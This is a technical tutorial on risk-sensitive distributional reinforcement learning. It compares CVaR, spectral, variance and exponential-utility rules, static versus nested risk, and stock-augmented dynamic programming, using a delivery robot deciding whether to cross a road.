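Subtracting a multiple λ of the variance is simple, and it works well when most of the spread comes from losses. The robot waits once λ exceeds 0.006. But above 0.1 it also rejects the DETOUR from the first section, which is at least as good as WAIT at every quantile. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) gives a clearer example of this failure. One controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four situations. With λ = 1, the rule selects the second controller, even though its cost is never lower.

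Value-at-risk is a single low quantile. It is easy to explain, and an error in the size of an extreme loss does not affect it, but this insensitivity is also its main weakness. At any level above 0.05, the robot crosses and would still cross if the collision returned −50 million.

A limit on the probability of a bad return has the same weakness, since it counts failures without regard to their size. Majumdar and Pavone consider such limits suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but not for losses that vary. The comparison between actions also depends on the threshold. Only 5% of crossings return less than 0, but half of all waits return less than 5, so raising the threshold from 0 to 5 makes WAIT look riskier.

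Théate and Ernst start from a limit of this kind. They aim to maximise the mean return while keeping the probability of a return at or below some minimum no higher than ε. Their agent maximises a weighted average of the mean and a tail score, which, as they acknowledge, only approximates this goal. If the tail score is the 0.1-quantile and the weights are equal, CROSS scores 8.5 and WAIT scores 5. The rule is meant to add caution, but it widens the lead of CROSS from 1 to 3.5. If the tail score is CVaR instead, the robot waits.

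### CVaR, spectral and distortion measures

CVaR depends on how bad the tail is, but not on returns above the α-quantile. At α = 0.1, WAIT scores the same as a guaranteed +4, although half of all waits return +8.

Spectral measures avoid this by giving some weight to every quantile. The weight φ(τ) is never negative, never rises as τ rises, and integrates to 1. A mixture of the mean and CVaR is the simplest useful case. If the mixture uses CVaR(0.1), the robot waits unless the mean has more than 96% of the weight. The dual-power measure uses φ(τ) = ν(1 − τ)^(ν−1). For a whole number ν, it equals the average return of the worst of ν independent attempts, which makes it easy to explain to an operator. With ν = 2, the worse of two crossings averages 4.15, compared with 5 for the worse of two waits.

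Distortion measures, as Dabney and colleagues use the term, are a wider class that can also favour risk. A function g changes which quantile levels the agent samples. The Wang measure uses g(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + η), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and a negative η makes the agent cautious. With η = −0.75, the collision at the kerb gets a weight of 18.5% instead of 5%, and safe crossings get the rest.

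A distortion's origin doesn't reliably predict its effect. Dabney and colleagues also tried a curve from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between gambles, with a parameter fitted to human subjects. People usually give rare events too much weight, but applying the curve to the sampled levels gives them too little, and the collision's weight falls to about 1.6%.

### Exponential utility

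Exponential utility, also called entropic risk, gives steeply more weight to worse returns. For small b it is close to the mean minus b/2 times the variance, but unlike that rule it never ranks a dominated action above the one that dominates it. With exponential utility, the robot waits once b exceeds about 0.01. The rule is also more consistent over many steps than most of the others (see the next section).

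Its drawback is extreme sensitivity to the worst outcome. With b = 0.1, a one-in-a-million chance of a return of −1,000 lowers the score of any otherwise ordinary action to about −862. A small error in the predicted size of that loss would outweigh everything else the critic had learned. The right b also depends on the units of reward. If the designer divides all rewards by 50, b must be 50 times larger to give the same choices. The same is true of λ in the variance rule.

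### Six conditions for a sensible rule

Majumdar and Pavone propose a way to narrow the choice. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit large enough to cover the costs of operation. The risk rule sets the deposit, and they argue that it should satisfy six conditions:

1. A robot that costs at least as much in every situation needs at least as large a deposit.
2. A fixed extra cost raises the deposit by that amount.
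3. Doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
4. Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits.
5. If their costs always rise and fall together, they need exactly that sum.
6. Robots with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit.

The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six conditions. Exponential utility satisfies the first, second and sixth. Majumdar and Pavone say the variance rule satisfies only the sixth, but it also satisfies the second, because a fixed cost does not change the variance.

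Value-at-risk fails only the fourth, but this matters for a fleet. At a level of 0.06, the quantile for one crossing is +10. If two robots cross independently, there is a 9.75% chance of at least one collision, and the quantile of their total return is −40. An agency using this rule would approve each robot separately but consider the pair risky.

A theorem from mathematical finance shows that a rule satisfies all six conditions exactly when it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, that is, a spectral measure. Majumdar and Pavone recommend this class for robots, though they doubt that the fourth and fifth conditions make sense for low-level control, such as keeping a humanoid's torso upright. The sixth condition is also open to some doubt, because it treats a broken robot and an injured cyclist as equal whenever the designer has assigned them the same loss, so it is only as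 good as those assignments.

### Computing the scores from a learned distribution

With 200 learned quantiles for each action, every rule takes a line or two of code, once the program has sorted the quantiles:

- **Mean and variance:** average the 200 values, then average their squared distances from the mean.
- **Value-at-risk:** read off the value nearest to the chosen level.
- **CVaR:** average the lowest 200α values. At α = 0.1 these are the lowest 20, which for CROSS are ten at −50 and ten at +10, giving −20.
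- **Spectral measures:** multiply each value by the share of φ that falls in its slice of probability, and add up the results.
- **Exponential utility:** apply the formula to the 200 values as if they were equally likely returns.
- **Threshold probability:** count the values below the threshold and divide by 200.

The number of quantiles limits how small α can usefully be. At α = 0.01 the score depends on only two values, and below 0.005 it is always the lowest value.

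With an IQN, computing CVaR at level α only requires drawing quantile levels between 0 and α instead of between 0 and 1. When 32 levels are drawn between 0 and 1, they all miss the collision in about one decision in five, as calculated earlier. With α = 0.1, about half the levels fall in the lowest 5%, where the collision lies, and the probability that none does is one in four billion. The estimate is still noisy, usually falling between −31 and −9, but using evenly spaced levels removes that noise.

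The network is trained little at the low levels a very cautious agent relies on, because only one in 100 of the random levels drawn during training is below 0.01. Querying the network at low levels doesn't make it more accurate there.

Dabney and colleagues tested these rules on six Atari games. Cautious rules clearly raised the average score in two games, while CVaR(0.1) lowered it somewhat in two others. A risk-seeking rule scored much lower than choosing by mean return in three games. The researchers suggest that caution may help an agent stay alive longer, which often brings more points. Because they reported only average scores, the results do not show whether caution improved an agent's lowest scores.

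### What alpha means

An α of 0.05 means that the agent compares actions by the average of their worst 5% of outcomes, not that it accepts accidents in 5% of trips. If every action is terrible, the agent will still pick one.

A more useful interpretation is that CVaR equals the lowest mean an opponent could produce by changing the outcome probabilities, if none can be multiplied by more than 1/α. At α = 0.25, the opponent can make a collision four times as likely, raising its probability from 5% to 20%. The score of CROSS is then 10 − 60 × 0.2 = −2, which matches the CVaR in the first section. A developer whose audit suggests that the critic may understate the probability of collisions by a factor of four therefore has a reason to choose α = 0.25.

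When α is very small, actions with different risks can get the same score. At α = 0.01, a crossing with a 5% collision risk and one with a 1% risk both score −50, so the robot gains nothing by walking to the safer crossing point. If a car could also mount the kerb and hit a waiting robot once in 100 waits, WAIT would score −50 too. At the extreme, an agent that considers only the worst possible outcome will avoid any action that could end badly. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a car that would never leave the garage because its goal is never to crash.

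### The price in data

Small values of α also need far more data. If a developer records 2,000 returns and sets α to 0.01, the score depends on only the 20 lowest. Suppose one crossing in 500 returned −1,000 and the other collisions still returned −50. A sample of 2,000 crossings would contain four returns of −1,000 on average, but anything from one to eight would be unremarkable. The true CVaR(0.01) is −240, but the estimate could be anywhere from −98 to −430.

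Rarer events may not appear in the data at all. An event with a probability of one in 10,000 per episode has about a 90% chance of not occurring in 1,000 episodes. Changing α cannot make an agent avoid a danger that is missing from both its data and its simulator.

The problem is worst for methods that train a policy directly on complete episodes. The standard method ranks a batch of episodes by return, keeps only the worst fraction α, and adjusts the policy to improve their returns. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that α is often between 0.01 and 0.05, which means discarding at least 95% of the episodes. A distributional critic learns from every transition, but its lowest quantiles still depend on the few bad outcomes in the data.

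### Agents that never learn to succeed

Discarding the best episodes can also stop learning altogether, which Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success. Their example is a maze where the agent gains 16 points for reaching the goal and loses a point per step, up to 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in a fifth of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This route still has the best mean return, but a longer route around the zone has the best CVaR.

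At first the agent wanders, and as many as 90% of its episodes reach neither the goal nor the guard, all with the same low return. With α at 0.05, the worst episodes in a batch then usually have the same return, so the training signal is zero. Training discards the few episodes that reach the goal by the long route, so the agent learns nothing from them.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that the agent is unlikely to escape by luck. If a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return, each batch has N episodes, and training lasts n updates, the probability of escape is at most

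n × e^(−2N(β − α)²).

With β at only 0.25, α at 0.05 and batches of 400, the probability of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

Their remedy has two parts. Training starts with α at 1, so that successful episodes count, and gradually lowers it. A separate program makes dangerous conditions more common, for example by placing the guard in more episodes, and corrects for this when calculating the update. The agent learned the long route. In tests on driving and server allocation, it also achieved a higher mean and CVaR than the standard method. In the driving test, the ordinary agent had an accident, while the standard cautious agent kept an unnecessarily long distance from the car in front. The second part requires control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but harder on a road.

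Other methods use the episodes that would otherwise be discarded. *Return Capping* (2025) trains on every episode but counts any return above a threshold as equal to the threshold. An agent that usually scores −32 can therefore learn from its first success, but gains nothing by taking risks to exceed the threshold. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) combines the CVaR update with one based on quantiles.

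### Giving some weight to the mean

A spectral measure is a simpler remedy because it can include the mean in the goal itself. In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) trained agents to maximise various spectral measures of the whole episode's return. The table shows their results on simulated trading and landing a spacecraft in wind. The measure in the last row is an equal mixture of the mean and CVaR(0.2).

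| Trained to maximise | Trading: mean | Trading: CVaR(0.2) | Landing: mean | Landing: CVaR(0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| CVaR(0.5) | 0.78 | −0.44 | 23.3 | −12.3 |
| CVaR(0.2) | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Mixture | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

In the trading task, the goals worked as intended. Giving more weight to the tail improved tail returns and lowered the mean. In the landing task, the agent trained on CVaR(0.2) had the worst CVaR(0.2) of the four, and the mixture was best on both measures. Moghimi and Ku attribute this partly to blindness to success. However, the landing results varied greatly between training runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 21 for CVaR(0.2), so the ranking could easily change with more runs. The experiment supports the claim that a cautious goal can fail to produce a cautious agent more strongly than it supports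 choosing an equal mixture.

### Navigation with adjustable preferences

A navigation experiment shows that strong caution can fail badly. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a small surface vessel that must reach a goal among obstacles, using short-range sonar, while whirlpools it cannot detect push it around. The paper compares an ordinary IQN with its own variant, PAIQN, which chooses actions early in training with randomly varied weights on the quantiles. These weights approach equality as training goes on, so the agent ends up learning to maximise the mean.

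The developers can then apply any rule to the trained critic. Besides CVaR at fixed levels, Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that lowers α near obstacles and a new "robust" rule. The robust rule starts with equal weights on 64 quantiles and shifts them towards low returns to make each action's score as low as possible, while keeping their Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights within a limit ρ. The table gives percentages for the hardest setting, with 150 different layouts.

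| Rule when deployed | IQN: success | PAIQN: success | PAIQN: collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR(0.25) | 17 | 9 | 91 |
| CVaR(0.5) | 43 | 83 | 17 |
| CVaR(0.75) | 67 | 81 | 18 |
| Mean | 73 | 83 | 18 |
| α set by distance to obstacles | 74 | 80 | 20 |
| Robust rule | not tested | 87 | 13 |

With CVaR(0.25), the most cautious setting, nine in ten PAIQN trips ended in a recorded collision. The study counts leaving the test area as a collision, so some of these vessels may have left the area while avoiding obstacles, without hitting any. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collisions to the rule discarding three-quarters of the distribution. The mismatch described earlier is another likely cause, because the critic is using predictions based on later actions that maximise the mean, not CVaR.

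The robust rule did best, but it is barely cautious. With exact quantiles and the limit used for the vessel (ρ = 0.005), it would use a collision probability of about 7.3% at the kerb instead of 5%. CROSS would score 5.6 and WAIT 5.8, so the robot would only just wait. The rule also beat the mean only narrowly, with 130 successes against 124 in 150 trials.

The second task used an indoor drone with four range sensors. Here ρ was 50 times smaller, and the robust rule was nearly the same as maximising the mean. It succeeded in 84.3% of trials, against 84.0% for the mean. The best fixed setting of the ordinary IQN, CVaR(0.5), succeeded in 70.2% but collided slightly less often, in 6.2% of trials against 7.0%. The new training method therefore helped the drone finish its task much more often but did not reduce collisions.

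### Planning inspections in orbit

Variance, despite its faults, can work where large deviations are nearly always losses. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Abdin, 2026) simulates a spacecraft with 25 days to inspect some of five targets. Each inspection earns between 1 and 4 points. Some targets are risky, perhaps because they are tumbling. Inspecting one of these earns 2.5 extra points with probability 0.85 but loses 8 points with probability 0.15.

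A risky target worth 2.5 has a mean of 3.05, 0.55 more than a safe target of the same value, and a variance of about 21.5. For this choice alone, the variance rule selects the safe target once λ exceeds about 0.026. Abdin trained QR-DQN agents with 200 quantiles, using three random seeds for each λ, and tested them on the same 4,000 missions. A mission counts as a loss if its total is negative.

| Policy | Mean return | Variance | 0.1-quantile | Missions with a loss |
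|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| λ = 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| λ = 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 2.42 | 7.5% |
| Random choice of target | 7.01 | 34.0 | −1.99 | 13.1% |

The most cautious agent gave up a quarter of the mean return to avoid about two in five of the losses. Its mean return was lower than that from choosing targets at random, so judging a cautious agent by its average score would be misleading.

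The problem is small enough to compute the best possible trade-off between mean and variance exactly by listing every order in which the spacecraft could visit the targets. At the same variance, the learned policies reached 94% to 96% of the highest possible mean. But the optimal policies closest in variance to the two cautious agents had losses in 14.2% and 11.6% of missions, more than the agents did. The optimal policies minimise the variance across all missions, part of which comes from some missions having more valuable targets than others. The agents instead penalise the variance that remains at each decision, most of which comes from risky inspections. An operator who cares about losses should therefore measure them directly, even when the agent's rule uses variance.

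### Who should set the level

The return distribution does not determine how much average return an agent should give up to avoid a collision. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes proxy agents, which copy their user's attitude to risk as a good financial adviser might, and off-the-shelf tools, whose developers set or tightly limit their attitude to risk. At the kerb, the owner gains from fast deliveries while drivers and cyclists bear much of the danger, which is a strong reason not to let the owner alone choose how cautious the agent is.

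The two approaches can be combined. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one language model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose any level within a range set by the developer, without retraining. They think no single level will suit every application, and suggest small values for medical advice and larger ones for creative writing. They found that feeding α into the model's parameters controlled its behaviour more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

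Regulators can also choose the rule itself. Majumdar and Pavone point out that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided in 2014 to replace value-at-risk with CVaR for market risk. They suggest learning a rule for robots from how people judge risk in the same task, though this would also copy people's mistakes.

Tuning α automatically can defeat the purpose of caution. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) trains several walking policies with different values of α, tries them in the new environment and settles on the one with the highest realised return. This is reasonable when falls are frequent and do little harm. At the kerb, 13 crossings in a row would pass without a collision about half the time, and after such a run the method would favour crossing. Even with unlimited trials, it would pick the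 policy with the highest mean, the criterion caution was meant to replace.

A setting is easier to defend if it follows from a limit on real outcomes:

1. The people responsible for the risk state the limit in plain terms, such as at most one collision in 10,000 crossings.
2. The developer trains and tests agents at several settings, as Abdin did, and records both the accidents and the mean return.
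3. The developer picks the setting with the highest mean return among those that meet the limit, allowing for sampling error. If a test contains no collisions, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 crossings.
4. The developer tests the chosen setting again on new cases, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.
5. The developer reports how far the setting could move before decisions changed.

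With Abdin's figures, a 10% limit on mission losses would suggest λ = 0.1, which would lower the mean return by about an eighth and leave no margin for error. At the kerb, the robot waits at every α below 0.5, so choosing 0.05 or 0.25 makes no difference to what it does at this crossing.

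## Applying the rule over many steps

A delivery involves many decisions, and choosing the action with the best CVaR at each one may not give the best CVaR for the whole delivery. An agent that maximises the mean avoids this problem, because the mean for a delivery is the average of the means that follow each possible first step. CVaR doesn't average this way, so the designer also has to decide whether the agent applies the rule once, to the whole delivery, or again at every step.

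### A choice that changes on arrival

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of losing 100 at the start. If it avoids the loss, it chooses between a guaranteed return of 0 and a gamble that returns +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The designer wants to maximize CVaR(0.35) for the episode.

At the start, the worst 35% of possible episodes include the 10% that lose 100, whichever choice the agent plans to make. With the safe choice, the other 25% return 0. With the gamble, the other 25% are the 9% of episodes that lose 20 and another 16% that win 10.

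- Safe: (0.1 × −100 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.35 = −28.6
- Gamble: (0.1 × −100 + 0.09 × −20 + 0.16 × 10) / 0.35 = −29.1

The safe choice is better. But an agent that escapes the loss and then recalculates CVaR(0.35) gets 0 for the safe choice and (0.1 × −20 + 0.25 × 10) / 0.35 = +1.4 for the gamble. It therefore gambles, which makes the episode worse for the designer.

The two calculations disagree because they use different tails. Only 0.25/0.9, or 28%, of the episodes that avoid the first loss are among the worst 35% overall, so the right level on arrival is 0.28, at which the gamble scores −0.8. After a loss of 100, every episode is in the tail, so the right level is 1 and the agent should maximise the mean. An agent with a whole-episode goal should therefore become more cautious after good luck and less cautious after bad luck.

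A plan is time-consistent if the agent still prefers the planned actions when the time comes to take them. Recalculating CVaR at a fixed level breaks this condition.

### Static, nested and per-step risk

Static risk applies the measure once, to the return of the whole episode:

CVaR_α(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …)

If the agent applies the rule to the total reward over a whole episode, an operator can check it by running many episodes and averaging the worst totals. But the best action may then depend on the rewards collected so far, which the ordinary state may not include.

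Nested risk applies the measure at every step to the risk-adjusted value of the next one:

V(s) = maxₐ CVaR_α(R + γV(S′))

*Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruszczyński, 2010) derives equations of this kind for tasks with a fixed horizon and for discounted tasks without one. The plan is time-consistent because each value is calculated from the choices the agent will make later, and the agent doesn't need to remember past rewards. However, the resulting number is generally not the CVaR of any total an operator could observe.

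Most distributional agents use per-step risk. In each state s, the agent picks the action a with the highest CVaR_α(Z(s,a)), where Z(s,a) is the distribution of the return from that point on. This works with an existing critic, and a developer can change α without retraining. But Lim and Malik (2022) showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that learning with this rule can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

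In the example above, the nested and per-step agents both gamble. The nested value at the start is −27.6, which is higher than the static CVaR of the same plan, −29.1. So nested risk is not always the more cautious measure at a given α, though it can be far more cautious when bad news arrives in stages.

### How nested caution builds up

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give an example with α at 0.1. The agent can take a guaranteed loss of 4 or continue. Continuing usually earns 2. The worst possible result, a loss of 5, requires four one-in-ten events in a row.

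Just before the last event, the worst tenth of outcomes is the loss of 5, so the nested value is −5. One step earlier, the worst tenth of outcomes leads to a state worth −5, so the value is −5 again, and so on back to the start. So the agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5. Under static CVaR(0.1), one of the plans that continue would have a value of about −0.005, and another would have a higher value.

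The score also depends on when the agent receives information. CVaR(0.25) for CROSS is −2 if the 5% collision risk resolves all at once. Suppose instead that a car appears with probability 0.2 and then hits the robot with probability 0.25. The overall risk is still 5%, but nested CVaR, which applies the rule at each step, is −50 once a car has appeared and (0.2 × −50 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.25 = −38 at the kerb. Dividing a task into shorter steps can therefore change how cautious the robot is, even if the overall collision risk stays the same.

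Gagne and Dayan compared the three approaches on a small grid above a lava pit. Leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left costs 2, and falling into the lava costs 15. Any move can slip one row downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. At α = 0.18, the agents behaved as follows:

- The static agent headed right from every row, even the one just above the lava.
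- The per-step agent set out to the right but turned back after slipping.
- The nested agent left on the left immediately.

The static agent takes risks near the lava because its slips have already put it in the tail of the return distribution measured from the start, and its goal is to raise the average return in that tail. An agent with the same α that started in the bottom row would turn back.

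### Adding the stock to the state

To pursue static CVaR, the agent needs to know how the episode has gone so far. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that one extra number is enough. Their method rests on another formula for CVaR, where G is the return of the episode and b is a target:

CVaR_α(G) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[max(b − G, 0)] }

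The expectation is the expected shortfall, the average amount by which the return falls below the target, where a return above the target counts as a shortfall of zero. (In finance, "expected shortfall" is also a name for CVaR.) For a fixed policy, the best target is the α-quantile of the return.

Once the target is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the average shortfall, which it can do step by step. In the worked example with a target of 0, an agent that has avoided the first loss expects a shortfall of 0 from the safe choice and 2 from the gamble, so it takes the safe choice. The plan scores 0 − (0.1 × 100)/0.35 = −28.6. With a target of 10, the expected shortfalls are 10 and 3, so the agent gambles and the plan scores −29.1. Between these targets, the score falls to about −32.7 near a target of 2.2 and then rises again, so a search that only moves to higher scores nearby could stop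 at the wrong target.

The stock c records the agent's position relative to the target. It starts at −b, and after each reward r it becomes

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Suppose γ is 0.8 and the agent still needs 4, so its stock is −4. After a step with no reward, the stock is −5, because a reward of 5 at the next step is worth only 4 now. After a reward of 2, the stock is −2.5. At every step, the stock plus the remaining return equals the whole-episode return minus the target, apart from a positive scaling factor. Minimising the shortfall from the present therefore also minimises the shortfall for the whole episode.

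At the kerb, the stock can reverse the robot's decision. If the robot is on schedule and still needs 8, CROSS has an expected shortfall of 0.05 × 58 = 2.9 and WAIT has one of 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it waits. If it has fallen behind and needs 10, the expected shortfalls are 3 and 4, so it takes the risk and crosses. If it is 50 ahead of its target, even a collision leaves no shortfall, so it has no reason to prefer waiting.

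### Distributional dynamic programming

Dynamic programming works out good decisions by repeatedly updating the value of each state from the values of the states that follow. The distributional version that Ávila Pires and colleagues developed stores return distributions instead of values:

1. Start with any guess at the return distribution for every combination of state and stock.
2. For each action, use the distributional Bellman equation to combine the reward with the stored distribution for the next state and next stock.
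3. Keep the distribution of the action with the smallest expected shortfall, given the present stock.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. If every episode ends within n steps, n rounds give an optimal policy. With discounting and no fixed horizon, the bound on the error shrinks by a factor of γ each round.
5. Try a grid of starting targets and choose the one with the highest value of b minus the expected shortfall divided by α.

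Since α enters only in step 5, the same solution can be used for every level of caution. Dividing by α also magnifies errors, so at α = 0.05 an error in the expected shortfall is multiplied by 20.

For tasks with a fixed horizon, the method requires the objective to have two properties. If one plan scores at least as well as another from every state and stock, it must still do so when the starting point is random. Multiplying all returns by γ must also leave their ranking unchanged. Without a fixed horizon, the proof also requires that a small change in the distribution changes the score by at most a proportional amount.

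The worked example shows that CVaR fails the first condition. The gamble has the higher CVaR after an escape, and there is no choice to make after a loss, yet the gamble is worse when the two cases are mixed. Expected shortfall meets all three conditions, so the method first converts CVaR into a shortfall.

### What works without the stock

Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a result by Marthe and colleagues (2024) that, in undiscounted tasks with a fixed horizon, dynamic programming without the stock can optimise only the mean and exponential utility, or rescaled versions of them. The table compares this with what dynamic programming can optimise with the stock.

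| Objective | Without the stock | With the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | Yes | Yes |
| Exponential utility | Fixed horizon, no discount | Fixed horizon, no discount |
| CVaR, through expected shortfall | No | Yes |
| Average distance from a target return | No | Yes |
| Probability of exceeding a target | No | Fixed horizon |
| Average of any other function of the return | No | Fixed horizon, no discount |

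Exponential utility works because e^(−b(past + future)) equals e^(−b × past) times e^(−b × future), where b is now the degree of caution. Past rewards multiply every action's score by the same positive number, so they cannot change the ranking. With discounting, a return that begins t steps into the episode counts only γᵗ times as much. To keep pursuing its original goal, the agent must therefore reduce b to bγᵗ, which means it has to keep track of t and becomes less cautious as the episode goes on.

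Choosing actions by their probability of exceeding a target can fail without a fixed horizon, because the agent may keep putting off the action that earns the reward. Suppose one action earns 1 and ends the task, while another earns nothing and lets the agent try again. The probability of finishing above zero is 1 whether the agent acts now or later, so the two actions tie, and an agent that always breaks the tie by waiting never earns anything.

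### Tests in grids and in Pong

Ávila Pires and colleagues built a deep-learning agent, DηN, by giving QR-DQN the stock as an extra input and having it choose actions by an expected utility such as the negative shortfall. They tested it for CVaR in a four-by-four grid with a safe exit worth 1 and a risky exit worth 3. Each cell next to the risky exit carried a penalty of 2 half the time. They trained 30 agents and ran each at several values of α.

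At low α, the agents went to the safe exit, and as α rose, they went to the risky one more often. The same trained network produced both behaviours because α only determined the starting stock. However, the penalty for choosing badly was small. Passing one costly cell leaves a total of about 3 or about 1, so even the worse result of the risky route nearly matches the safe exit.

Some episodes returned 0, a poor result at any α. Ávila Pires and colleagues trace these failures to errors in the estimated distributions. If the chosen target is wrong, every action can appear to have no shortfall, and the agent then picks at random. Meanwhile, each division by γ makes a negative stock more negative, until the agent can no longer reach the target.

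In another grid test, the agent had to finish quickly while keeping a second reward above a set minimum. With the loosest minimum, the best route took three steps. The agent averaged 3.4 steps when the weight on the shortfall was 50 and 6.0 when it was 500. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that the larger weight magnified small prediction errors, which made the agent too conservative.

The Pong experiment tested whether an agent could control its return, but it didn't test caution. The agent had to finish as close as possible to a requested discounted score, sometimes by letting its opponent win points. For requests between −4 and 2, the average error was between 0.14 and 0.29. When asked for 4, the agent averaged only 2.26, perhaps because the training data contained too few high scores.

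To make this possible, the researchers shortened episodes from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because at a discount of 0.997 and 15 decisions a second, a point scored after a minute adds only 0.07 to the return. They also used stock editing, which rewrites recorded experience as if the agent had started with a different stock. The edit is valid when the stock does not affect how the environment behaves. The agent could not reproduce its results without stock editing.

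### Rewarding progress towards the target

Bäuerle and Ott's original calculation stores average shortfalls instead of distributions. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in it. The agent gets no signal until the end of the episode, and the calculation converges to the right answer only from carefully chosen starting values. If every value starts at zero, the updates leave them all at zero.

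Muni and colleagues instead set the reward at each step to the decrease in the agent's shortfall. If the agent is 10 short of its target and earns 4, it receives +4. If it is 5 ahead and loses 3, it receives 0, but if it loses 12, it receives −7. With this reward, the updates converge from any bounded starting values.

Ávila Pires and colleagues derive the same reward from a more general result. An agent that predicts only averages can therefore maximise static CVaR if it has the stock and this reward. A distributional critic can also be used to maximise static CVaR, but it is not required. It lets a developer score the same policy under several objectives without training a new critic for each.

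In the experiment, a simulated robot lost 1 per step and 10 for entering a crater, and it sometimes moved in an unintended direction. A single training run covered every α from 0.01 to 1. At lower α, the robot took longer routes and entered fewer craters, and at low α it achieved a higher CVaR than the robot that maximised the mean return. When learning from experience, the program updated all stocks from each recorded step, much as in stock editing.

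These results come from tables that divide the stock into about 5,000 values. The guarantee for such a grid is loose. The CVaR of the resulting policy is within γΔ/((1 − γ)α) of the best possible, where Δ is the grid spacing and γ is the discount. This bound is about 20 when Δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.05. In practice, the upper and lower estimates converged as the grid became finer.

### Why tracking the risk level fails

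The agent can track the risk level instead of the stock. In the worked example, the level starts at 0.35 and becomes 1 after the loss or 0.28 after the escape. The level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to divide into a grid than the stock, which has no obvious range.

The approach comes from the interpretation of CVaR as the lowest mean an opponent could produce by changing probabilities. If the opponent multiplies the probability of next state s′ by ξ(s′), the level there becomes αξ(s′):

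CVaR_α(return) = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_αξ(s′)(return from s′)

Each ξ(s′) can be at most 1/α, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. This formula, called the dual decomposition, is correct for a fixed policy. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed also using it to find the best policy, by choosing the best action for every combination of state and level. Several later methods use this approach.

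*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can fail however finely the program divides the levels. In its counterexample, α is 0.5, and the agent has an equal chance of receiving +10 or reaching a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and +100 with probability 0.6. Measured from the start, the safe choice has a CVaR of 0 and the gamble has a CVaR of −14. The decomposition gives 4, which no policy can achieve.

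The error comes from reversing the order of moves. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy and the opponent then finds the probabilities that hurt it most. The decomposition lets the agent see those probabilities before it acts, which a real agent can't do. If the opponent always sent the agent to the choice, the agent would gamble for a mean of 40, so the opponent sends it there only 60% of the time, which gives a value of 4. The corresponding decomposition for value-at-risk works because it contains two maximisations, whose order doesn't matter.

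Gagne and Dayan based their static calculation for the lava grid on Chow's method, so that policy may not be exactly optimal.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to inconsistent levels. In a version of the counterexample, the policy takes the safe option because it uses a level of 0.5 at the choice. But once it does, the worst half of episodes is exactly those that reach the choice, so the level there should be 1, and at that level the same policy would take the gamble.

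They also proved that a better algorithm cannot fully fix the method. When they add a third action to the choice, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to a level of 0.5 at that choice, but each starting level requires a different action. So a policy that sees only the state and the level cannot be optimal for all three.

Godbout and Durand therefore recommend training a separate policy for each intended level, and they say stock methods have the same restriction. The experiments above contradict this, since one trained agent worked for many levels. Each level can have its own starting target, so the stock when the agent chooses can differ even if the tracked level would be the same. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexamples do not affect methods that track accumulated reward.

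### What Lim and Malik's method fixes

Lim and Malik modify ordinary distributional agents instead of solving the full problem with the stock. Their agent sets a target at the start, adjusts it for the rewards received, and chooses actions by how far their returns fall below it. In the worked example, an agent that escapes the first loss would keep its target of 0 and play safe, whereas a per-step agent would gamble. Lim and Malik also change the Bellman update to match, and the best CVaR policy is a fixed point of the new update. In their tests on synthetic and real data, the method learned policies with better CVaR.

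The repair is partial because, as Ávila Pires and colleagues point out, the agent uses the stock to choose actions, but its critic predicts returns from the state alone. At the kerb, a robot waits if it needs 8 and crosses if it needs 10. The critic can't distinguish these cases, so it predicts a single distribution for both, and the robot relies on that prediction when it makes earlier choices.

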